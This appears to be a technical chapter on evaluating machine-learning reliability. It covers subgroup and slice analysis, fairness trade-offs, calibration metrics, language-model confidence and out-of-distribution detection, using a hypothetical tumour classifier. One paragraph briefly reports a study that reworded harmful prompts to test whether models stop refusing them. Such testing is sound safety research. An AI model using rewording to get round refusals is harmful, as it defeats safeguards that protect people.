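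Robustness to deliberately altered inputs matters most when someone gains from a wrong answer, can alter the input and can try repeatedly. All three conditions often hold in content moderation, but they normally don't in the hospital, where images go straight from the scanner to the archive. Controlling access to the archive would probably protect patients more than making the classifier resist tiny changes in colour. If an insurer used the same classifier to check images that claimants upload themselves, a ratio of 0.40 would be a serious problem.

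## Finding the subgroups and edge cases where a system fails

A subgroup is a set of test cases that share a feature, such as patients of one age group or images from one scanner. High overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a subgroup, as the tumour classifier's errors among patients under 40 showed. Assessors look for weak subgroups by reporting results for each one they can name, then searching for others they hadn't thought of.

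### Reporting results by subgroup

Suppose 400 of the tumour classifier's 10,000 test images show a rare type of tumour. The classifier gets 320 of them right, or 80%, and the 80 it gets wrong are all missed cancers. It gets 9,180 of the other 9,600 images right, or 95.6%, so its overall accuracy is still 95%, even though its error rate on the rare type is more than four times as high as on the rest.

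The margin of error for a subgroup depends on the size of the subgroup, not the whole test set. For 400 images and an accuracy of 80%, it is about 4 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap. If the test set had only 20 such images and the classifier got 16 right, the Wilson interval would run from 58% to 92%. A good score on 20 images isn't very reassuring either, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% on the group has about a one in five chance of getting at least 18 right. A subgroup report should therefore give the number of cases and the interval beside each score, and list very small groups as untested.

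Very small groups are common in medical records. Kumar and Rose's *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) uses records of 43,663 hospital stays by heart-failure patients at a Boston medical centre. Only 45 of the stays were by Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients, and 13% of those ended in death. Any estimate of the share of deaths a model correctly predicts in that group would therefore be based on about six deaths.

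Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. Dividing the tumour images by five age bands, two sexes, four scanners and three hospitals gives 120 subgroups, averaging 83 images each. If the classifier were equally accurate on all of them, an assessor who tested each one at the usual 5% level could expect up to six to look worse by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, but it also hides real weaknesses. A subgroup of 83 images would need at least 13 errors to count as worse, when about four would be normal.

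A better approach is to treat the weak groups found in the first round of results as possible failures and test each one on new images. Before anyone sees the results, the team should write a short list of groups it already has reason to worry about, such as patients with small tumours. Correcting for multiple comparisons across so few groups reduces statistical power only slightly.

### Missing group labels

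An assessor can report results only for groups that the records identify. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) notes that practitioners in many fields often lack group labels. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used six public collections of chest X-rays, only two of which record patients' race.

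Patients with missing labels may also differ from the rest. In Kumar and Rose's Boston data, 17% of stays by patients of other or unknown race ended in death, compared with 8% for white patients. An assessor who dropped those records would exclude some of the sickest patients.

Many developers don't publish subgroup results. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that 11 had compared results across groups of mothers. Five of those found accuracy gaps of more than five percentage points. Teams that suspect a problem may be more likely to check for one, so five in 11 is probably a poor estimate of how common such gaps are. None of the 78 studies specified in advance how large a gap would be acceptable.

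### Hidden stratification

Even complete patient records may leave out the feature that causes the errors. Hidden stratification occurs when a labelled category contains unrecognised types of case on which a model performs differently. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see in an X-ray. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis because an untreated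 pneumothorax can be fatal.

A radiologist discovered the problem by reviewing the model's errors and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. This kind of audit doesn't require a list of groups in advance, but it depends on what the auditor happens to notice and can easily miss a rare group.

Specialists can instead list the subtypes they consider important and label the test images accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture model that found 98% of fractures overall. It found only 90% of subtle fractures, but there were just 38 of these, so that figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. The labelling is slow, and it can't reveal a subtype that nobody listed.

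The researchers also tried clustering, in which a program groups images that the model represents similarly and compares the groups' error rates. On the chest X-rays, this largely separated images with drains from those without. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error group and 84% of those in a low-error group. On X-rays of arms and legs, clustering barely separated the subtypes the researchers already knew about.

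### Automatic slice discovery

Later programs search more systematically for subgroups on which a system performs poorly. Researchers call these subgroups slices and the search slice discovery. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the best-known methods, which works in three steps.

1. A network trained on pictures and captions converts each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers.
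2. Domino groups images that are alike in content, in their right answers and in the model's predictions, which tends to bring similar mistakes together.
3. It looks for a phrase whose numbers are close to those of the group, and offers that phrase as a description.

In tests on 1,235 settings with a known weak slice, Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed the other 64%, so if Domino finds no weak slice, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

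A slice is useful only if people can work out what it represents. Johnson and colleagues showed slices to 15 computer-science students, who described where they thought an object-detection model was failing. The researchers then collected other photos that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object. Of the descriptions based on Domino's slices, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for a rival method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for a random selection of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random selection was statistically significant.

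The descriptions that fitted a slice best were no more likely to be correct than the others. Slice-discovery programs look for errors, so they may group the photos of skiers in fog that the model got wrong and leave out the many foggy photos it got right. A hospital that acted on a similarly misleading slice could spend money collecting images it didn't need. It should first test the description on new images, including ones the classifier gets right.

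Some evidence from medical images suggests that slice discovery can find weaknesses that analysis based on patient records misses. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, including a hospital tag in the corner, and made both misleading clues to disease. Ordinary subgroup analysis, using only the records of the other mark, missed the large performance gaps caused by the tag. A simplified version of Domino found them without records of either mark. On unaltered X-rays, the same method found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. These groups did not match divisions by sex, age or ethnicity, and dividing the images by recorded features revealed no group that weak.

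The same method found a group of 738 skin images that the classifier got right only 5% of the time. This low accuracy may come partly from the method itself, which uses the classifier's predictions to help group the images. Only 17 of the 738 images showed cancer, so the group probably consists largely of false alarms. When a disease is rare, any group of images flagged as diseased will have low accuracy, whatever else the images have in common.

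Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped images by their balance of coarse and fine detail, which can reflect the scanner or later processing, rather than by content. The AUC varied up to nearly twice as much between these groups as between random groups of the same size and mix of labels. Images that fitted no large group often had a much lower AUC, but sometimes a higher one. The method is therefore better at choosing images for an expert to inspect than at predicting which ones the model will get wrong.

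*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent comparison, testing six methods on four datasets with known weak groups. For each weak group, the researchers took the best-matching slice and measured what share of its ten most typical images belonged to the group. Domino's average ranged from 41% to 86%, depending on the dataset and model. Spotlight never exceeded 25%, and simple clustering never exceeded 21%. The researchers' own method, also called CB-SLICE, scored between 78% and 100%.

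CB-SLICE does well partly because it uses more information. It relies on a model that first predicts named features, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then bases its answer on them, so a wrong answer can often be traced to a wrong feature. Someone has to supply or generate labels for these features. If the labels leave out a scanner's corner mark, the method may be unable to identify it as the cause.

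Rankings of these methods also depend on the test. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) found that Spotlight beat Domino on synthetic images but lost to it on real photos. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard evaluation and that real data have no complete list of weak slices. A high score for finding known slices doesn't show how many unknown ones a method missed.

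### Behavioural tests and generated tests

Behavioural tests check whether a system can do something it should be able to do, using examples written for the purpose. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models this way, in *Beyond Accuracy* (not the satellite-image study of the same title). *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes CheckList's three kinds of test, which would also suit the tumour classifier.

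- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases that the system should always get right, such as large, obvious tumours.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as erasing the scanner's corner mark.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer a certain way. If an editor enlarges a tumour in the image, the classifier's confidence should not fall.

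In one trial, a team used CheckList on its commercial program for judging whether text is positive or negative and found new bugs, despite having already tested the program extensively. In another, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. These results show that a structured list helps people think of tests, but not how often users would encounter the bugs, because the test cases don't follow the mix of cases in daily use. CheckList also can't test for weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

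Language models can now write many tests, but people still need to check them. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) reworded harmful prompts to see whether two models would stop refusing them. Automatic graders flagged 312 failures, but human reviewers confirmed only 19. Tests can also miss real failures. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) warns that generated software tests can pass while checking almost nothing.

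### Edge cases and expert review

An edge case is a rare or extreme input within the system's operating conditions. Suppose one patient in 5,000 has a metal implant that hides part of the image. A random test set of 10,000 images would contain about two such patients, too few to measure how well the system handles them. The hospital would have to search its archive for more.

In *Your ML model passed every test*, Pandey (2026) recommends testing on a few hundred edge cases chosen by people who know where the system breaks, and adding new ones after every incident. Pandey claims that such a set catches failures that 10,000 random examples miss. The claim is based on professional experience, not a controlled comparison, but it is plausible for rare inputs. For the tumour classifier, radiologists could contribute scans that have fooled colleagues, and technicians the kinds of scans that machines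 often spoil. These experts will still overlook some failures, especially mistakes that no person would make, such as relying on a mark in the corner of a scan, so it makes sense to combine expert review with slice discovery.

An assessor should report edge-case results separately. Adding 300 deliberately difficult images to the main test set would lower the accuracy score even though the system's accuracy in daily use had not changed.

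### Three definitions of fairness

A classifier that regularly fails one group of patients is unreliable for that group, so fairness is partly a question of reliability. Researchers have proposed several definitions of fairness, and three are especially common.

- Equal error rates: patients with tumours are equally likely to be missed in every group, and healthy patients are equally likely to get a false alarm.
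- Calibration within groups: among patients to whom the classifier gives a 30% chance of a tumour, 30% have one, in every group.
- Equal selection rates: the classifier raises alarms for the same share of patients in every group.

A classifier generally can't satisfy the first two definitions at once if tumours are more common in one group than in another. The table gives a small example with equal error rates.

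| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with a tumour | 50 | 20 |
| Tumours found | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Healthy patients with a false alarm | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Alarms that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

An alarm means an 80% chance of a tumour in group A but only a 50% chance in group B, so no single probability is right for both. The developer could raise group B's chance to 80% by cutting its false alarms from 16 to 4. But then 5% of healthy patients in group B would get a false alarm, compared with 20% in group A, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

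The same conflict arises when a classifier gives each patient a probability instead of a simple alarm. Let p be the share of a group with tumours, m₁ the average score of patients with tumours, and m₀ the average score of healthy patients. If the scores are calibrated, their average across the group must equal p:

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

This rearranges to:

p × (1 − m₁) = (1 − p) × m₀

Equal error rates at every alarm threshold would give both groups the same m₁ and m₀. But if p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0, so every prediction must be perfect. The conflict disappears if tumours are equally common in both groups, and it is small if they are nearly so.

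The classifier raises 50 alarms in group A and 32 in group B, so equal selection rates would take 18 more alarms in group B. Only four tumours remain to be found there, so at least 14 healthy people would have needless tests. Requiring equal selection rates makes more sense when the recorded answers are suspect, for example when past hiring decisions serve as the record of who was a good candidate.

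Yang and colleagues found the conflict in models they trained to recognise chest X-rays with no disease. Models with smaller differences in error rates between groups tended to have larger differences in calibration. The correlation was −0.85 for age groups and −0.73 for sex.

### Gender Shades and the healthcare cost algorithm

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but only 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Johnson and colleagues credit the finding with helping campaigners change how developers assemble face datasets and with informing public debate about regulating the technology.

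A year later, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the program's developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

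The original program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a subgroup test that used cost as the right answer would have found little wrong. Before comparing groups, an assessor should check that the labels measure what matters and do so equally well for everyone.

### Whether fairness carries over to new sites

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, then tested them on X-rays from elsewhere. They measured how much the rate of the more harmful error, usually a missed disease, differed between groups. At the original hospital, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points. Some training methods closed the gaps at that hospital with little loss in overall AUC.

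Those improvements often failed to carry over to other sites. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a disease and a patient characteristic, such as age or race. In five of them, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but weak. Overall AUC carried over much more consistently, so a hospital can't assume that a model will be fair at a new site just because it remains accurate there.

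*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a model trained at Stanford that wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate there. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A developer can compare the change for each group to decide whose images to collect next.

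The researchers also looked for a way to choose a fairer model before seeing data from the new site. On average, models whose internal features revealed the least about patients' age, race or sex had smaller gaps at new sites than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original site. This can help in choosing between models that are otherwise equally good, but it doesn't replace testing at the new site. Removing information about age or sex could also do harm when it is medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer.

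Kumar and Rose tried to improve predictions of death among heart-failure patients by giving small racial groups more weight in the training data, copying those groups' records or generating artificial ones. They trained models on data from Boston or from earlier years at Stanford, and tested them on Stanford patients from 2021 to 2024. Again, none of the methods consistently raised the AUC within racial groups.

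Their results also show that a small gap between groups can hide poor performance. An existing clinical formula had an accuracy of 93% to 96% on the later Stanford patients, yet it identified none of the deaths, so its miss rate was 100% in every racial group. *FairLLaVA* (2026) likewise found that several models that interpret medical images had small gaps between groups but much lower performance overall. A report should therefore give each group's error rates as well as the difference between them.

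### Whether fairness belongs in a reliability score

Corso and colleagues list fairness among the requirements for AI systems but leave it out of their reliability score, whereas HELM includes it. Fairness belongs in the score mainly because a group's miss rate is an ordinary measure of reliability. Developers also tend to work on what a score covers, and the ultrasound review suggests that many skip a fairness check when nothing requires one.

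Fairness is best assessed separately mainly because its definitions can't all be met at once, and choosing between them depends on values. Anyone who uses a formula that reduces fairness to one number accepts the choice built into it. If that number is then averaged with other scores, a good result on noisy images can offset a high miss rate among Black patients. Yang and colleagues urge practitioners to choose the definition that suits their use, and warn that enforcing equality between groups can make results worse for everyone.

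Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of the work. Error rates and calibration for each group are measurements, so they belong with the other reliability results. Which differences are acceptable is a judgement, which the hospital should make with clinicians and patients before it sees the results. It might, for example, require the classifier to miss no more than 6% of tumours in any group. This limit protects the worst-served patients without rewarding a developer for making the others worse off, although it still permits some inequality.

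The classifier would fail that requirement on the rare tumour type, where its miss rate is 20%. *One Size Fits None* (2025) proposes that medical models come with a leaflet, like those packed with medicines, listing results for each subgroup and warning about groups with little data. It also insists that developers still have to fix the weaknesses they publish. The hospital could tell radiologists not to rely on the classifier to rule out the rare type while the developer collects more examples to try to lower the miss rate.

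## Checking whether a system recognises when it is likely to be wrong

A general warning that the classifier often misses a rare tumour type is of limited use to radiologists, because they can't tell in advance which patients have it. It would help more if the classifier gave low confidence to the images it gets wrong. This requires good discrimination, which means that confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones (the term doesn't refer to unfair treatment here). A system can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse, so an assessor should measure both.

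### Expected calibration error

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a perfectly calibrated model as one whose share of correct answers equals its confidence at every level of confidence. No finite test can check every level, so assessors group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin. Suppose the tumour classifier's 10,000 test images fall into three bins.

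| Average confidence | Images | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 1,000 | 750 | 75% | 12 points |
| 97.2% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% | 7.2 points |
| 99.8% | 7,000 | 6,950 | 99.3% | 0.5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

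For the classifier, this is 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.072 + 0.7 × 0.005, or 0.03. Its confidence is about 3 percentage points too high on average, and it is overconfident in every bin. The gap is four times as large as the average among the least confident images, which are the ones a radiologist would most want to know about. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.12 here.

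The choice of bins affects the result. If half the answers in a bin are overconfident by 10 points and the other half are underconfident by 10 points, the bin shows no gap. Very small bins can make even a perfectly calibrated model appear to have an error. In a bin of 50 answers that each have a 90% chance of being right, luck alone produces an average gap of about 3 points. A report should state how the assessor chose the bins and how many cases each one contains.

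### The area under the ROC curve

To measure discrimination, an assessor can try every possible confidence threshold and plot the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The result is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. At a threshold of 99%, for instance, 73% of the tumour classifier's right answers lie above the line but only 10% of its wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is the measure from the sepsis studies, applied here to right and wrong answers instead of patients with and without sepsis. Ties count as half:

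AUC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of the classifier's 9,500 right answers with each of its 500 wrong ones gives 4.75 million pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 3,577,500 of them, and another 895,000 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.85. The formula printed by Rabanser and colleagues counts ties as zero, which would lower the figure to 0.75. The difference matters for language models because they often output the same round confidence value for many answers, which produces ties.

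Suppose the classifier gave every image a confidence of 95%, equal to its overall accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such constant confidence has a calibration error of zero but gives right and wrong answers identical scores. The AUC would therefore be 0.5. If the classifier instead kept its three bins but labelled them 51%, 52% and 53%, the order would be the same, so the AUC would still be 0.85, but the calibration error would be about 0.42.

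### The Brier score

The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Lower is better. If an answer has a true chance a of being right, its expected score is:

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is zero only when c equals a, so a system can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The example of the constant 95% shows that ECE is not a proper scoring rule.

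The tumour classifier's Brier score is 0.044. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes how such a score splits into three parts. The first reflects how mixed the outcomes are, and is 0.0475 for a classifier that is right 95% of the time. The second, which is subtracted from the first, reflects how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones (0.0058). The third is the penalty for poor calibration (0.0025). If the classifier reported 95% confidence every time, it would score 0.0475, which is only slightly worse. A low Brier score can therefore come mostly from accuracy, so it is not by itself evidence that the confidence levels are useful.

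### Passing doubtful cases to a doctor

Abstention means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. If the hospital sends a doctor the 1,000 images with the lowest confidence scores, those images include 250 of the classifier's 500 errors.

| Images the classifier answers | Errors among them | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 500 | 95% |
| 9,000 | 250 | 97.2% |
| 7,000 | 50 | 99.3% |

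A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of cases answered. If confidence were useless, the curve would stay flat at 5%, because referring images at random removes right and wrong answers in proportion. If discrimination were perfect, the error rate would reach zero after 500 referrals. The hospital can use the curve to see how many referrals it needs to reach a given error rate, and where further referrals stop reducing it. The last 50 errors have the same 99.8% confidence as 6,950 right answers, so no threshold can separate them.

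The curve covers only the images that the classifier answers. If the doctor gets 90% of the 1,000 referred images right, 100 of them are still misread, and the classifier and doctor together are right 96.5% of the time. If the doctor gets only 75% right, overall accuracy is no better than without referral. Images that are hard for the classifier are probably hard for people too, so the hospital should measure the doctor's accuracy on referred images instead of assuming it matches their usual accuracy.

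Referring a fixed number of images requires only discrimination, but calibration matters when someone sets the threshold by the stated confidence. A hospital might let the classifier answer alone above 95%, assuming that each such answer has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. The classifier would then answer alone on the 2,000 images in the middle bin, where 10% of the answers are wrong. It is safer to choose the threshold from error rates measured on labelled images and check it on a second set.

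### What temperature scaling repairs

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by one number, the temperature T. For a classifier with two categories, the formula is:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Here z is the raw output for the chosen category minus the raw output for the other category. A temperature of 1 leaves the confidence unchanged, and a higher temperature moves it towards 50%.

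The T that best fits the tumour classifier's results is about 1.4. Its three confidence levels become roughly 80%, 93% and 98.8%, and its calibration error falls from 0.030 to 0.013. The calibration error doesn't reach zero because a single value of T can't correct three different gaps exactly. The order of the images stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.85, and sending 1,000 images to a doctor still leaves 250 errors.

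On real networks the improvement can be much larger. Guo and colleagues found calibration errors of 4% to 10% on most of their image and text datasets. For one network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Temperature scaling also beat more elaborate methods on most of the image tasks. Guo and colleagues argue that networks become overconfident because a large network can get nearly every training example right and then keep reducing its training loss by raising its confidence.

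### Calibration under distribution shift

A temperature fitted on data from three hospitals may be wrong for a fourth. If the tumour classifier's average confidence after scaling stayed near 96% there while its accuracy fell to 85.5%, it would be overconfident by about 10 percentage points.

Ovadia and colleagues distorted photographs in 16 ways at five strengths and found that both accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortion grew. With temperature scaling, calibration error was low on mild distortions and much higher on strong ones, but still lower than with no correction. Ensembles performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

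Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three recent image-model designs were underconfident on familiar photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. On a new set of photographs collected to match the original, the recent models' calibration errors fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while those of older designs rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

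Shift still raised recent models' confidence relative to their accuracy. Their confidence had started too low, so the change brought the two closer together without making the models suitably cautious. Temperature scaling removes this initial underconfidence, which had offset the effect of shift. For EVA, another recent design, scaled confidence was worse than unscaled confidence by 0.018 and 0.034 on the two strongest levels of distortion.

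The satellite-image study *Beyond Accuracy* found that well-calibrated models became severely overconfident under heavy simulated cloud. On two of its datasets, calibration error rose from 0.023 on clear images to 0.44 under heavy cloud for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.024 to 0.25 for general-purpose image models. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles corrected this. Another method roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Abstention also failed under the heaviest cloud, where the models were confident enough to answer for nearly every image but averaged only 15% accuracy.

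Simulated cloud is a harsh test, and results from real changes of site are more encouraging. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms from new scanners and tissue slides with different stains. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones had clearly better calibration under shift than models trained from scratch, and ensembles improved it further. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures when fitting the temperature, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, also helped. But this often made calibration worse on familiar data and tended to hurt ensembles. Ensembles did best under shift when the researchers scaled each model before combining them.

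A hospital that can label a few hundred of its own images has the simpler option of refitting the temperature on them. Choosing one number takes far less data than retraining a classifier. The hospital should still redraw the risk–coverage curve, because a new temperature can't restore discrimination that the classifier has lost.

### Confidence from language models

An image classifier produces a number for each category, but a language model writes text, so an assessor first has to decide what counts as the model's confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) groups methods for estimating confidence into three families.

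- Token-level methods use the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answer. Many commercial services don't reveal these, and a correct answer can have a low probability simply because there are many ways to word it.
- Consistency methods ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. They cost more, and a model that repeats the same mistake will look confident.
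- Self-reported confidence comes from asking the model how sure it is. This works with any model, but the number is itself generated text and may reflect a habit of phrasing.

Ren and colleagues compared 27 such methods on three sets of medical cases, revealing each case to the model a little at a time. No family of methods was dependable. Some self-reporting methods did better than the others on two of the sets but much worse on the third, which came from medical licensing exams. The sets were small, with 171 to 231 cases each, so some of the variation may be due to chance. Ren and colleagues also point out that early in a consultation, a diagnosis can fit everything the patient has said so far and still be wrong because the patient hasn't yet mentioned an important symptom. Calibration on complete cases would not reveal this problem.

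Self-reported confidence is often far too high in weaker models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), it averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, was right 16% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.78 using the confidence it stated in words and 0.50 using token probabilities.

Stronger models are generally better at recognising when they are likely to be wrong, but not always. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for *ConfidenceBench* and put them to 15 models three times. Models could work out the answers to some questions, but others were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A system that guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview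 both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than this baseline. The worst score was 0.367, from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models.

The paper stresses that its most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This claim is weak because the model's Brier score equals the best score to three decimal places, and the Brier score measures more than calibration. The five models that did worse than guessing are much better evidence that accuracy and useful confidence don't always go together.

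Some more recent models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. Those answers had an average confidence of about 98, but only about 82% were right. A user would also have little basis for choosing which answers to check, because almost all the scores were in the same narrow range. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the task and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

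Results also depend on when the assessor asks for a model's confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence estimates from before and after they attempted each problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUC for predicting errors rose from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.79, which is fairly good. The gains were modest on factual recall, perhaps because writing out a recalled answer reveals little about whether it is right. Weak advance estimates are a problem for developers who want to use confidence to decide, before a model attempts a question, whether to send it to a more expensive model.

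Each of these results applies to a particular model, prompt and kind of question, so an assessor should measure confidence with the same wording that users will get.

### Detecting inputs the system was not built for

Suppose somebody sends the tumour classifier a scan of a knee. The classifier can answer only "tumour" or "no tumour", and either answer would be meaningless. An out-of-distribution detector should catch such images. It gives each image a score and flags it if the score crosses a threshold.

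The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence as its score and flags inputs with low confidence. Other detectors use the features that the network computes just before its answer. They measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, allowing for how widely the training features spread in each direction.

A hospital can set the threshold using normal images alone, for example at the value that 95% of them pass. The system will then flag about 5% of normal images. To learn how many foreign images it will miss, the hospital needs to test the threshold on foreign images of the kind it expects to receive.

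*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on three kinds of medical image. "Near" inputs resembled the training data, such as brain scans showing a stroke given to a classifier trained only on Alzheimer's disease. "Far" inputs came from a different field of medicine or part of the body. The table gives the AUC of three detectors.

| Detector | Cells, near / far | Surgery, near / far | Brain scans, near / far |
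|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.78 |
| Distance to similar training images (KNN) | 0.62 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.38 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Features and confidence combined (ViM) | 0.63 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.98 / 1.00 |

Near inputs are usually harder to detect than far ones, and other studies support this. The detector in *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) was perfect on far inputs but had an average AUC of 0.90 on near ones. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes an even harder case, in which the familiar and foreign images could show the same face with different expressions. But the surgery results show that far inputs can be hard to detect too, since an AUC of 0.33 means that the classifier was usually more confident on foreign images than on familiar ones.

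For example, when Gutbrod and colleagues' surgical instrument classifier answered "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images but 94% on images unlike any it had been given before, which showed robotic instruments operating on pigs. The unfamiliar instruments had features close to those of a grasper, and the classifier had no category for other instruments.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment to these detectors will fully solve the problem. Low confidence means that a model can't choose between the categories it has learned, which can happen with a normal but ambiguous image. Unusual features are also a poor guide, because a network learns only the features that help it tell its own categories apart. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then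 showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and a feature-based detector did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54.

This also explains why detectors disagree. Each responds to a different kind of strangeness, so the best choice depends on which foreign images the system receives. When Li and colleagues selected the features that best revealed one set of foreign images, detection of other sets got worse. In the medical tests, the top detector had an average AUC of 0.96 on near inputs, but it was set up using examples of foreign images and relied heavily on differences between scanners and stains. It did much worse on an unfamiliar type of cell from the same scanner and institution as the training images. The 0.96 is therefore a poor guide for a hospital worried about unfamiliar tumours on its usual scanner.

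### False alarms when foreign inputs are rare

Even a detector that does well in tests can raise mostly false alarms in use if foreign images are rare. Suppose 1% of the images the hospital receives are foreign, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 20% of normal images. Out of 10,000 images, it would flag 95 of the 100 foreign ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 normal ones, so only 95 of its 2,075 alarms (4.6%) would be correct.

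If half the images in a test set were foreign, 83% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Assessors often include many foreign images in test sets because they need enough of them to measure detection, so they should recalculate the result for the share expected in use. For half the alarms in the hospital to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about 1% of normal images while still catching 95% of foreign ones.

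Simple checks can catch some of the inputs that a system is likely to get wrong. Hospital image files usually record the body part and the scanner model, so ordinary software can stop a knee scan from reaching a classifier meant for another body part. These records are sometimes wrong, and they can't be used to detect an unfamiliar disease, but checking them takes almost no computation and rarely rejects a suitable image.

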